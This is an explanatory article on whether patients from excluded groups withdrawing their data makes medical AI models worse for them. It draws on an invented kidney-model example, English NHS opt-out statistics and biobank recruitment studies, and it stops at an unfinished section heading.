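# Data withdrawal by excluded groups and its effect on AI models

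## The claimed loop and its four links

Data withdrawal is any act by which people take information about themselves out of use. Examples include opting out of a research database, declining to join a biobank (a store of donated samples and health records), hiding a drug habit from a doctor, staying away from the clinic and deleting an app. Researchers in medicine and in computer science have argued that withdrawal can make bad service worse for excluded groups, meaning people who get worse access, treatment or accuracy than others because of who they are or where they live. Many AI models learn from people's data, so if an excluded group withdraws more than everyone else, developers have less data about it, their models work worse for it, and its members have a further reason to withdraw.

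Told in one breath, this sounds close to inevitable. It is really four claims, and an investigator could test each of them separately:

1. A group gets poor access, poor treatment or poor accuracy.
2. Because of that, more of its members withdraw their data.
3. The data left over for training then represent the group worse.
4. The next version of the model, trained on those data, makes more mistakes on the group.

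The last of these leads back to the first, and that makes it a loop.

### An invented case

Suppose a hospital network has 100,000 patients, of whom 15,000 (the "harbour patients") belong to a community that settled near the docks a generation ago and mostly speaks another language at home. Interpreters are scarce, and nearly every family has a story of a doctor dismissing someone's concerns. The network uses a model to flag possible early kidney disease from health records. The model misclassifies 15% of the harbour patients and 12% of the other patients.

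A model of this kind is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. To train it, developers pool the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know, use the formula to predict each outcome, and adjust the numbers until the predictions improve. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims for the lowest average error across all the records. Every record counts equally, so a group's effect on the average is proportional to its share of the records. A formula can therefore have a very low average error and still do very badly on a small group.

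This matters when the best formula for one group is not the best for another. For example, a certain blood result might signal kidney trouble in most patients but often be harmless in harbour patients because of their diet. A lopsided version of the formula relies heavily on that result, and does well on the majority but badly on harbour patients. An even version relies on it less, and does somewhat worse on the majority but much better on harbour patients.

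| | Lopsided version | Even version |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the other 85,000 patients | 10% | 12% |
| Error on harbour patients | 30% | 15% |
| Total mistakes with all 15,000 harbour records in the pool | 13,000 | 12,450 |
| Total mistakes after 5,000 harbour patients opt out | 11,500 | 11,700 |

When everyone's data is included, the even version makes fewer mistakes, so the network uses it. After one bad winter in the clinics, a third of the harbour patients opt out of the research database that supplies the developers' training data, but hardly anyone else does. When the developers retrain, fitting the formula again on the current data, the lopsided version makes 200 fewer mistakes than the even one, and the error rate for harbour patients doubles.

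Meanwhile, the average error falls from 12.45% to 12.1%, so the developers can reasonably think they have improved the model. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes the same effect in online services, where overall accuracy can rise as a badly served minority shrinks, because errors on that minority count for less in the total.

The example is deliberately set near a tipping point. If 3,000 harbour patients had opted out, the even version would still have won, by 12,000 mistakes to 12,100, and nothing would have changed for anyone. If a third of the patients in every group had opted out, the harbour share of the pool would have stayed the same, and so would the choice of formula. Real training also moves through a continuous range of formulas, so the damage would usually come on more gradually. Still, the example shows that withdrawal does this damage only if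 the group withdraws faster than others, by enough to matter, and its members differ from the majority in some way that the model needs to learn.

### Forms of withdrawal, and people nobody asked

The acts that count as withdrawal have quite different effects, both on the person and on the data.

| Act | Does the person keep the service? | What the data lose |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of research use | Yes | The whole record, as far as research goes |
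| Declining to enrol | Yes | A record that never arrives |
| Withholding information | Yes, though staff know less | One fact, usually with no sign of the gap |
| Avoiding a service | No | Every entry from then on |
| Leaving a product | No | New data; the old data often stay |

On the last row, *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Even a successful deletion changes a model only if the company then retrains or scraps it, as the US Federal Trade Commission forced one company to do with its face recognition models in 2021. The paper is concerned with protest through "data strikes", in which people hold data back until a technology company gives way. A strike by the harbour patients would put little pressure on the developers,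 because the patients' departure improved the only number the developers were watching.

Avoidance is the most drastic form of withdrawal from health care, and the hardest to count. For *Beyond trust*, Mulrine, Blell and Murtagh (2021) spent six months of 2019 with ten community organisations in Teesside, in north-east England, that work with asylum seekers, people in poverty, people with addictions and others on the margins. One portrait, a composite of several people's accounts, describes a man on a methadone programme who now avoids doctors where he can, after a hospital doctor suggested that his illness was self-inflicted and that he should go untreated. Participants also said they would stop using health care if they learned that their records might go to the Department for Work and Pensions, which decides on benefits. This is good evidence that bad treatment and fear of data sharing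 can drive people away from care. It doesn't show how many, because the researchers did not set out to sample a population and the threat to stop using health care was a stated intention.

Many people are missing from health data without having withdrawn anything. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) describes "invisible" missing data, giving the example of Black patients in the United States whose hearts stop outside hospital. Bystanders and ambulance crews are less likely to resuscitate them and take them to hospital, so fewer of them ever have a hospital record. Indigenous Australians in intensive care are a less clear case, because they are almost four times as likely as other patients to discharge themselves against medical advice. El Mir and colleagues suggest that racism, communication barriers and an unfamiliar setting probably all contribute. Leaving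 ends the record, but hardly anyone who does so is thinking about data.

Research recruitment has the same ambiguity. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, a 2005 review of 20 mostly American studies with over 70,000 people, found only small differences in consent, and where groups differed, minorities tended to be slightly more willing. *Disparities in Clinical Trial Participation* surveyed 300 cancer patients at one Midwestern hospital. Of the 96 who had ever been invited to join a trial, 81 accepted, and 70% of the 204 who had not been invited said they would be willing. But *Demographic and Health Behavior Factors Associated With Clinical Trial Invitation and Participation* (Williams, Senft Everson and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 3,689 American adults, found that Black respondents were more likely than others to be invited and less likely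 to accept. So neither refusal nor a lack of invitations explains every case. Both leave the same gap in a dataset, but inviting more people would do little to close a gap caused by refusal.

### Leaving the service and leaving the dataset

The clearest version of the loop comes from consumer products. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) starts with a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Users with such an accent get discouraged and stop using it. The company then has fewer recordings of that accent, so the next version handles it worse and more of these users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call the growth of this gap "disparity amplification". Every step is plausible because users depend on the recogniser's accuracy and notice its errors, and when they leave, the company loses their future data.

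A patient who opts out of research, by contrast, does not give up any care. The NHS's *Opt out of sharing your health records* explains the two settings available in England. A Type 1 Opt-out is a form that stops a GP surgery from sharing a patient's data for research and planning, and the National Data Opt-out covers NHS England and other health and care organisations. With either one in place, staff still use the patient's information for that patient's own care, such as a referral or a prescription. Opting out also does not protect the patient from a bad model. The 5,000 harbour patients who left the database still have their kidneys assessed by the formula that their absence helped to produce.

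They also seem unlikely to find out. A missed diagnosis looks the same whether a tired doctor or a biased formula caused it, and an error rate only shows up across hundreds of patients. Many patients do not know that such models exist. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a 2026 survey at an American hospital system that mainly serves poorer patients, 43% of respondents had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited replied, and they were comfortable with technology, so the true figure may well be lower.

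This weakens the return half of the loop in medicine. Product users react to accuracy directly. A model's mistakes affect patients only through worse care, and patients can also react to how staff treat them, what the neighbours say and news about who gets the records. But patients lose almost nothing by opting out, whereas people who leave a product have to do without it, so a fairly mild grievance might be enough to set off withdrawal. A health database could therefore lose an excluded group quite quickly without the loop ever repeating.

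Withdrawal can also make a model's performance harder to measure. When users leave a product, they disappear from both the customer base and the data, so the company's tests still describe the people it serves. When patients opt out of sharing data, the hospital goes on treating a group that its data no longer properly cover, and a test on the remaining records reveals little about those who left. People who avoid care altogether are an intermediate case, because they lose the service as the app user does, but illness tends to bring them back, often later and sicker.

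### The Michigan account of exclusion cycles

The medical version of the claim draws heavily on "Exclusion cycles", a 2022 article in *Science* by Ana Bracic, a political scientist at Michigan State University, Shawneequa Callier of George Washington University and Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Bracic had developed the underlying theory outside medicine. Her book chapter *Theory* draws on the history of Vienna's Jews, Muslims who moved to France, Black and Latino boys growing up in Oakland, and the Batwa, a marginalised people in Uganda. In this theory, a culture hostile to a minority leads to discrimination, and members of the minority develop strategies to survive it. The majority dislikes those strategies and mistakes them for traits of the minority, which reinforces its hostility.

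*Artificial intelligence in medicine may increase exclusion* (Weir, 2022) lists withdrawal among the survival strategies that carry over to medicine, alongside self-advocacy, where patients argue their own case with staff. Price described the rest of the loop in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Expert Q&A*. In research recruitment, bias leads to inadequate recruitment, which weakens engagement until minority patients seem uninterested in research. In AI, developers train systems on records of biased care and on unrepresentative datasets. The systems give biased recommendations, patients resist them or react badly, and the resulting records are used in the next round of training. The cycles also feed one another. Even an entirely unbiased doctor who relies on a biased tool will probably make biased decisions, which then become records too.

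The Michigan cycle is not quite the same as the four-link loop, because it depends on people misreading patients. A recruiter who believes that harbour patients dislike research stops approaching them, and their data are missing although nobody refused. In the AI cycle Price describes, data need not be missing, because the data collected can be misleading. A patient who ignores advice from a system that has been wrong before is recorded as someone who doesn't follow advice. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* similarly defines "AI exclusion cycles" by clinicians misconstruing what patients do in response to discrimination. Evidence for the Michigan account may therefore not be evidence that withdrawal harms models, and a hospital with no opt-outs could still have the full Michigan problem.

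The article supports its claim by fitting known findings into a theory. Price says that the recruitment part relies heavily on one earlier study of consent rates in a single programme, the Michigan Genomics Initiative. Consent rates measured once can show that groups differ, but not that the difference is growing, which a cycle requires. The idea has spread regardless. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support*, from October 2026, proposes a similar loop in which research that leaves out young people shapes apps that then fail to engage them.

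### What each link needs by way of evidence

Evidence of poor accuracy comes from error rates by group, measured on the model in actual use, and these are scarce. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products and found 77 that reported both the size of a demographic group and the product's performance on it. More systems need studies like *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding*, which examined how a model's performance varied across demographic groups in north-west London one year after deployment. Evidence of poor treatment has to come from patients' experience and outcomes, and a hospital can have either problem without the other.

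A difference in withdrawal rates between groups does not by itself show that bad service caused it. To test that claim, an investigator has to compare people who had bad service with similar people who did not, or the same people before and after, and has to know whom the programme asked. Stated distrust is weaker evidence of withdrawal than a recorded opt-out.

The effect on the data is the easiest link to check, at least in outline, by comparing the training pool with the full population the model serves. Comparing the number of patients may not be enough, though, because the harbour patients who opt out may be sicker than those who stay, or may have had worse care.

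To show that a model gets worse, researchers have to train it with and without data from the missing people, or from a good stand-in for them, and compare its errors on the group. The loop also requires someone to retrain the model in use, and many medical models stay fixed for long periods. Of the 168 AI devices that American regulators authorised in 2024, 28 came with an agreed plan for later changes, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Makers of the other 140 can still release new versions, but a loop that repeats once every several years poses a different kind of danger from one that repeats every night.

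Even good evidence for all four links, gathered in four different places, would not show a loop. Showing one would require following a single system through at least two retrainings and recording, for each group, the quality of service, the rate of withdrawal, the share of the training data and the error of the next model. The changes would have to come in the right order. A comparison would have to rule out other causes, such as a newspaper scandal that raises opt-outs everywhere or a new laboratory machine that makes the model less accurate. Giving the retrained model to some hospitals months before others would help a good deal. If harbour patients at the early hospitals began to opt out faster and those at the late ones did not, the return link would have real support. The effect would also have to be strong enough on each turn to keep the gap growing, since in a weak loop the gap eventually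 stops growing.

Hashimoto and colleagues gathered evidence on part of the loop for a consumer product. They paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard-American English with the help of an autocomplete system, then asked the workers whether they would keep using it. From the answers, they estimated the rate at which users of each dialect would stay, and they simulated the rest of the loop because a live experiment would have been "prohibitively expensive". The workers were responding to mistakes that real models had made, which is not true of most evidence on withdrawal. But no user left, and the repeated rounds in which the group shrinks and the model gets worse for it took place only in the simulation.

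## Counting who opts out: the English health service

The English health service runs the best documented opt-out scheme. Patients have been able to object to wider use of their records since January 2014, and officials have published counts since 2016. This makes the scheme a natural place to test the second link of the loop, that badly served people withdraw more. The counts are good evidence of how many people opt out and when, but poor evidence of who those people are, which is what the link depends on.

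### What each opt-out blocks

The Type 1 opt-out applies at the GP (family doctor) practice, and the National Data Opt-out applies in the rest of the health and care system. The national opt-out replaced the type 2 opt-out in May 2018. NHS Digital, the national data body that has since merged into NHS England, converted existing type 2 opt-outs into national ones, so a researcher can treat the type 2 and national counts as one series.

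Both settings have gaps, most of them deliberate. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) lists the cases in which a type 2 opt-out did not apply, including studies the patient had specifically agreed to join, court orders, anonymised data and the control of infectious disease.

A model developer can't look up a single opt-out rate, because the rate depends on which opt-out applies to the dataset. *Opt out rates over time*, a November 2025 note by the campaign group medConfidential, describes the GP data that NHS England gathered in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. The data left out patients with a Type 1 opt-out but kept those with a National Data Opt-out. According to the note, the research body Health Data Research UK began a project in 2023 that fed these data into an AI model. The million or so people who had taken the national opt-out in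 2021 would still have been in the data unless they had also filled in the Type 1 form.

### Computing a rate

NHS Digital calculates the national opt-out rate by counting the distinct NHS numbers (every patient has one) with an opt-out, excluding people who have died, and dividing by the number of living patients on GP registers. Its *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* has weekly figures from May 2021 onwards, broken down by age, gender, area and deprivation but not by ethnicity.

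Leaving out the dead matters because an opt-out stays on the system after the patient dies. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* service page gives 3,619,104 opt-outs and a rate of 5.40% for November 2024. Those figures imply 67 million registered patients, but England has about 57 million people, probably because the count includes dead patients and the rate excludes them.

GP registers have a similar problem with "ghost patients", people who remain on a practice's list after they have died or joined another practice. In December 2017 practices had 58,880,877 patients on their books, while the estimated population of England was 55,765,513. A register that is too long makes the opt-out rate too low. If Piel and colleagues had divided that month's 1,403,335 type 2 opt-outs by the population, the rate would have been 2.52% instead of 2.39%. The difference is small nationally, but ghost patients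 may not be spread evenly. Where people move house often, a register may be well out of date, which would make patients look more willing to share their data than they are.

Type 1 opt-outs are harder to count. According to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*, the figures are instances of a code in GP records, so a patient recorded at two practices is counted twice, and nobody can remove the duplicates. Adding the Type 1 and Type 2 rates would also count patients with both opt-outs twice. In December 2017 the rates were 3.07% and 2.39%, which add up to 5.46%. But patients could ask for both on one form in those years, and according to medConfidential almost everyone with one had the other, so the true share of patients who had opted out was probably nearer 3%.

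The strangest figures come from individual practices. Of the 6,854 practices with a usable rate in December 2017, 188 had a type 2 opt-out rate above 10%, and 24 had a rate above 50%. A few regularly reported more opt-outs than patients. NHS Digital said this was because the opt-out count included people who had died, moved away or registered for a different type of service, while the patient count did not. That could account for rates over 100%, but it doesn't really explain rates above 90% at practices with thousands of patients, and Piel and colleagues questioned whether all those people had asked to opt out. *National data opt out programme*, a study of the consequences for maternity services, raised the same question about figures from a year later, when some practices recorded every patient as having opted out.

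medConfidential disputes the suspicion that a few practices opted their patients out by default. In 2018 the NHS wrote to people whose type 2 opt-outs it had converted, and medConfidential argues that anyone who had never asked for one would have complained or reversed it, whereas the total kept rising. This is weak evidence, since many people ignore official letters and the opt-out stayed in place if they did nothing. Type 1 opt-outs are still oddly concentrated, with fewer than ten practices holding a tenth of them, or about 200,000. medConfidential says these practices generally ask new patients directly whether they want to opt out, though it allows that some may have set the opt-out by default. If asking explains the concentration, rates elsewhere are low partly because patients were not asked.

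At least one fault instead left opt-outs uncounted. NHS Digital admitted that it had never received type 2 opt-outs that patients registered after 31 March 2015 at practices using SystmOne, a records system made by TPP, so it could not honour them.

These faults need not distort the national opt-out rate much, but they matter in local data. A developer who finds one neighbourhood missing from the training data could easily attribute the gap to distrust when the cause was one practice's registration form.

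### Ethnicity and deprivation

The figures most relevant to the claim about excluded groups come from hospital records. In January 2017 NHS Digital analysed how type 2 opt-outs affected data for 2015–16. From that analysis, Piel and colleagues reported outpatient opt-out rates of 4.61% for patients recorded as Black, 2.87% for white patients and 1.91% for Asian patients.

Black patients opted out at a rate 60% higher than white patients, which is the sort of difference the loop requires. But Asian patients opted out a third less often than white patients, so belonging to an ethnic minority was not by itself associated with more opt-outs. The gaps are also small in absolute terms. If Black patients made up 4% of the records before the opt-outs, they would make up about 3.93% afterwards, a far smaller change than the harbour community's loss of a third of its records.

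The difference may not reflect what patients wanted, either. In the same analysis, local rates ran from 0.61% in part of West Yorkshire to 11.51% in part of Greater Manchester. If a few practices with near-total opt-outs served many Black patients, they could produce a gap between ethnic groups on their own. Ruling this out would require comparing Black and white patients at the same practices, but NHS Digital did not release rates by ethnicity at that level. The SystmOne fault covers the same period, so some refusals are probably missing too. The figures also include only people who had outpatient appointments, so someone who stays away from doctors, like the man on the methadone programme in Teesside, may not be counted.

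According to its guidance for data users, NHS Digital compared hospital records for 2017–18 before and after opt-outs were applied, with totals for broad ethnic groups, but those records date from three years before the number of opt-outs jumped. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) analysed the jump but could not repeat the ethnic comparison because the data were not available to them. The published figures therefore don't show whether the gap between Black and white patients has since widened, closed or reversed.

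The evidence on deprivation, if anything, points away from the claim that people in poorer places opt out more. Piel and colleagues matched each practice's postcode to the official deprivation index and found lower type 2 opt-out rates in the most deprived areas in 2017. Tazare and colleagues did much the same for 6,570 practices in June 2021 and found large variation but no clear trend. In *Questions of trust?*, a later analysis by the health think tank Nuffield Trust, rates again fell as deprivation rose, while medConfidential describes the dashboard figures as broadly flat. A practice's postcode is only a rough guide to how its patients live, and a low rate in a poor area could mean that patients are content to share their data, that they do not know about the opt-out, or that the register still lists many people who have died or moved away.

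### The surge of 2021

Opt-outs rise in jumps that follow announcements. Patients first opted out in large numbers in 2014, during the row over care.data, a planned national database of patient records that failed because the public did not trust how the records would be shared. By April 2016 the type 2 opt-out rate was 2.17%. The number of people with a type 2 opt-out then rose gradually, by about 10,000 a month, for reasons that Piel and colleagues could not identify.

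On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to collect the coded GP records of patients in England in a central database, with names replaced by codes. Patients had until 23 June to object. In a Commons debate, an MP who had joined a legal challenge to the plan called it "a data grab that few knew existed" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 24th June 2021*, 2021).

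Between the end of May and the end of June, 1,339,862 more people opted out, an increase that would have taken eleven years at the 2017 pace. The national opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. Tazare and colleagues broke the change down by age and sex.

| Group | Rate, end of May 2021 | Rate, end of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.77% | 4.97% |
| Female | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Male | 2.51% | 4.41% |
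| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 20–29 | 2.88% | 5.70% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

Before the surge, people in their seventies had the highest opt-out rate. Of those who opted out that June, 88% were between 20 and 69. Tazare and colleagues did not study motives, but these people seem to have been those who followed the news and could find the right web page in time. Poor care seems an unlikely cause, because patients' treatment did not change in those few weeks and the government's plan is enough to explain the timing.

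Many of them may also have used the wrong setting. The plan concerned GP records, which the Type 1 opt-out protects most directly, but medConfidential estimates that Type 1 opt-outs rose by only about a quarter. The campaigners blame NHS England for clearly signposting only the national setting. If they are right, the opt-out rate for each setting depends heavily on which form officials advertise.

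The government delayed the plan by two months under threat of an injunction. In July 2021 it promised not to collect any data until it had met several conditions, which Kamall (2022), a health minister, set out in the parliamentary answer *Medical Records*. One was to clear a backlog of opt-outs, so the official counts that summer may well have been lower than the number of people who had objected.

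The opt-out rate in England rose in a step and then stayed almost flat, at 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.40% in January 2024. If there were a loop in which each round of withdrawal set off another, the rate should have kept climbing. A small group could still be leaving steadily without moving the national figure, though, and nobody would see this without rates by ethnicity.

### Palantir and the rise of 2026

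The latest controversy is over the Federated Data Platform, software for using data across the NHS that the American company Palantir supplies under a £330 million contract. Palantir also works with the military, and British campaigners object to its alleged links with US immigration enforcement. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) reports that opt-outs were broadly stable through 2025 and spiked in May and June 2026. The public affairs consultancy Portland did the research for Understanding Patient Data, whose funders include NHS England, the health department and the medical charity Wellcome.

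On 21 August 2026 James Frith, the minister for health innovation, wrote about the platform to Layla Moran, who chairs the Commons Health and Social Care Committee. Parliament's site lists the letter as published on 2 September (Frith, 2026, *Correspondence from Minister Frith*). According to the news site The Next Web, Frith counted about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 more in the four months before the letter. He wrote that he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data, and he attributed the recent rise to media interest.

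Sixty thousand people is about 0.1% of the population and less than a twentieth of the number who opted out in June 2021. Palantir is a plausible cause, but other events may also have contributed. In April 2026 a breach at UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers, put half a million people's records up for sale, and there was an ongoing debate about digital identity cards. The best evidence for Palantir's particular effect comes from a Kantar poll of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, reported in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Among people who remembered news about Palantir, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it did not. For the Biobank news, the figures were 29% and 32%. The question combines people who might opt out with people who already had, so it can't show how many of the 60,000 opted out because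 of Palantir.

Frith also gave the committee a yardstick that is wrong. He wrote that the 2021 plan had pushed the national rate above 5% from below 1%. The published rates look like this:

| Date | Rate (type 2, then National Data Opt-out) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2.17% | Piel and colleagues |
| December 2017 | 2.39% | Piel and colleagues |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Tazare and colleagues |
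| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Tazare and colleagues |
| January 2024 | 5.40% | Tazare and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 5.6% | medConfidential |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Understanding Patient Data |

None of them is below 2%. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, England* also gives 2.4%, or one patient in 41, for March 2018, just before the National Data Opt-out began. The mistake makes the 2021 surge look nearly twice as large as it was, and the 2026 rise look trivial by comparison. Still, Frith is right that the recent rise is small. Even if all 60,000 people had opted out after 31 May, the rate would be about 5.7%.

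The national rate is a poor measure of feeling about Palantir because the opt-out did not apply to the Federated Data Platform in April 2026, when the parliamentary answer *NHS* (Ahmed, 2026) responded to a question about the legal basis for setting opt-outs aside. Patients who opted out to avoid the company had withdrawn their records from medical research but not from the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform itself by the end of September. The opt-out statistics do not include those objections.

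### What people believe they have done

In the May 2026 poll, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, against an official rate of 5.62%. The figures are not quite comparable, because the poll covered the whole of the UK and some respondents may have been thinking of the Type 1 form. But even if nobody had both opt-outs, the two together would cover about 9% of patients, so at least two thirds of the people who believed they had opted out were probably mistaken.

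Most of the people who said in the poll that they had opted out probably never had, so the poll is weak evidence of what people who opt out are like. Understanding Patient Data describes those who said they had opted out as engaged and fairly trusting. For example, 64% were confident that the NHS protects their data, compared with 52% of all respondents. Respondents from ethnic minorities also reported opting out more than others, which would fit the claim about excluded groups. But women reported opting out less than men, whereas in the official statistics women opt out much more than men, so the poll is weak evidence about ethnicity too.

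Polls about intentions give even higher numbers. In polling summarised by medConfidential, about 40% of people in 2014, and close to half by 2025, said they would opt out after the current rules were explained to them. medConfidential campaigns for stronger opt-outs and chose which polls to cite, but some of the polling was published by Wellcome, which funds research that uses patient data. Such polls predict behaviour poorly, whoever commissions them. Tazare and colleagues cited YouGov polling suggesting that private management of the NHS platform would probably increase opt-outs greatly. When the NHS announced the platform in 2023, about 20,000 people opted out.

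Lack of awareness explains part of the gap between how many people say they want to opt out and how many do. In the 2026 poll, 36% of people did not know that they could opt out, and another 21% were unsure. The low official rate therefore partly reflects how well the option is publicised, and it would most understate the wish to withdraw in the groups that officials reach least.

### Who withdraws

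The clearest findings about who opts out are that women do so more than men, that adults of working age now do so more than the very old, and that 1.3 million people, equal to more than a third of the present list, opted out in June 2021 amid controversy over a government plan. None of this is evidence that those who opted out had been badly served. The published tables don't show whether excluded groups were well represented among the people who opted out that month or hardly represented at all.

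There is better evidence that some excluded people have reasons to withdraw. NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports a consultation, commissioned with the health department, in which the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy spoke to 72 people from groups that earlier research had missed. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse in particular feared that someone would misuse their data and wanted to show disapproval of some uses. Many of them considered the choice to opt out essential, however secure the data were, but the summary of the findings does not include the number who had opted out. They were also afraid of where the data might end up, and a hospital could not allay that fear by treating them better or by making its models more accurate.

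No English dataset described here links a person's opt-out to the care they received, so even a perfect ethnic breakdown would not show why people opt out. If Black patients opted out more, the cause could be bad treatment, news about immigration enforcement, or the practice they use. A breakdown would still be useful. NHS Digital produced one from hospital records in 2017, when the national opt-out rate was less than half what it is now, and NHS England could presumably do the same with current records. It could then repeat the breakdown each year, which is the minimum needed to see whether one group's share of the data is shrinking.

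## Counting who never joins: biobanks and opt-in programmes

In England, officials can count the patients who opt out, but most biobanks are opt-in, so researchers may use a person's data only if that person agrees. People who refused, people who never opened the letter and people who never got one are all missing from the dataset, and nobody can tell from it who belongs to which group.

To find out whether an excluded group is really withdrawing, an investigator has to follow it through recruitment. In a typical programme, a person must be eligible, be invited, see the invitation, agree to join, and stay long enough to supply the data, such as by giving blood. The share of a group that ends up in the dataset is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so small differences compound. If the harbour patients were four-fifths as likely as other patients to pass each of the five stages,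 they would end up in the dataset at about a third of the others' rate (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An investigator who looked only at consent would find one modest gap and might well mistake it for the whole explanation.

### Who gets asked: the Michigan Genomics Initiative

Hospitals recruit from their own patients, who differ from the public. The US Census Bureau and researchers at the University of North Carolina compared medical records with census data, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026). The records left out healthy people, people who had not sought care (more of them men than women), and people who could not get care, such as the uninsured.

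The Michigan Genomics Initiative, a biobank at the University of Michigan's hospital system, recruits from a much narrower group. Its recruiters try to approach every adult having blood drawn before surgery. This is convenient because the patients are already waiting and a nurse is already drawing blood, but it excludes anyone who doesn't need surgery. *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity* (Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compares all the adults the hospital system treated between April 2012 and December 2019 with those who were eligible for the biobank and those who enrolled. Bracic and Price, who co-wrote the Michigan account of exclusion cycles, also co-wrote this paper.

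| | All patients | Eligible | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,242,826 | 95,206 | 67,687 |
| White | 69.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Black | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Asian | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Other race, or none recorded | 18.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic (of any race) | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Median age | 50.7 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

Only 7.7% of patients were eligible. They were older than the hospital's patients as a whole, more often male and white, and from better-off neighbourhoods, because its surgical patients tend to be.

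Much of the rise in the white share from 70% to 87% comes from more complete records, because staff recorded race more reliably for surgical patients than for everyone else. Among patients recorded as white, Black or Asian, the white share rose from 85% of all patients to 91% of those eligible and 93% of those enrolled. The Asian share fell from 5.7% to 2.2% at the eligibility stage alone, before anyone was asked to take part.

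Among eligible patients, 71.1% enrolled, but 47.6% of Black patients, 48.1% of Asian patients and 26.4% of white patients did not. Among Hispanic patients, 62.9% enrolled, compared with 71.4% of other patients. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues call the people who did not enrol decliners, but they had no data on whom recruiters approached and assumed that recruiters had approached everyone eligible. A patient is counted as refusing even if a recruiter ran out of time or guessed that the patient would not be interested. The consent materials were also only in English, so some patients could hardly have agreed. The non-enrolment rates are therefore upper limits on refusal, and can't be used to detect the misjudgement by recruiters that the Michigan account describes.

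Black patients who enrolled in the biobank tended to live in better-off neighbourhoods than the hospital's Black patients overall, while white patients who enrolled lived in slightly poorer neighbourhoods than its white patients overall. A check on racial shares alone would show that the biobank had too few Black patients, but not that poorer Black patients were especially underrepresented.

The effect of declining a biobank depends on the data a model needs. Everyone treated at the hospital system signs a general notice, and researchers can then use their records for low-risk studies without asking again. Patients who turned down the biobank withheld a blood sample and broad permission for research, but their ordinary medical records stayed available. Their data would therefore be missing from a model that needed genetic data, but not from a kidney model trained on those records.

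### Seventy-one unopened messages in every hundred

In Our DNA SC, a genetic screening programme in South Carolina, recorded whether people saw the invitation, a stage missing from the Michigan data. The programme, run by the Medical University of South Carolina and the genomics company Helix, tests healthy adults for inherited risks of high cholesterol and certain cancers. During the pilot, which began in November 2021, staff at ten clinics contacted 23,269 patients through the hospital's online patient portal. *Lessons Learned from the Pilot Phase of a Population-Wide Genomic Screening Program* (2022) reports that 1,976 of them, or 8.5%, enrolled. The rate was 10.5% among white patients, 8.71% among Asian patients and 3.46% among Black patients.

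The threefold gap in enrolment between white and Black patients is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. Only 28.9% of Black patients opened the invitation, compared with 46.2% of white patients, and Black patients declined less often than white patients did. The published rates allow a rough breakdown of the gap, assuming that everyone who enrolled or declined had opened the invitation.

| Of every 100 patients contacted | White | Black |
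|---|---|---|
| Never opened the message | 53.8 | 71.1 |
| Opened it, but neither enrolled nor declined | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| Declined | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Enrolled | 10.5 | 3.5 |

Explicit refusal explains none of the seven-point gap in enrolment between Black and white patients, but unopened messages explain a good part of it. If Black patients had opened the message as often as white patients, and the extra readers had enrolled at the same rate as the Black patients who opened it, 5.5% would have joined, closing about two points of the gap. If the extra readers had enrolled at the rate of white patients who opened it, the gap would have closed by nearly four points.

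The rest of the gap comes from people who opened the message but did not enrol. About 12% of the Black patients who opened it enrolled, compared with 23% of the white patients. Some of those who did not respond must have decided against it without saying so, since a person who feels uneasy after reading about a DNA test can close the page without pressing "decline". Others had said they were interested but never completed enrolment. The staff interviewed 20 patients, five of them African American, which is too few to show how common each reason was. One, a 55-year-old African American man who was interested in the study, had not responded because he rarely looked at the portal "unless my kids tell me I got a message".

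Other people were left out before any messages were sent. The organisers chose clinics partly because many of their patients had active portal accounts, and patients had to speak English and have an appointment within the next seven days. Among those who enrolled, only 56% had given a sample by July 2022, but this rate did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

### What the default does

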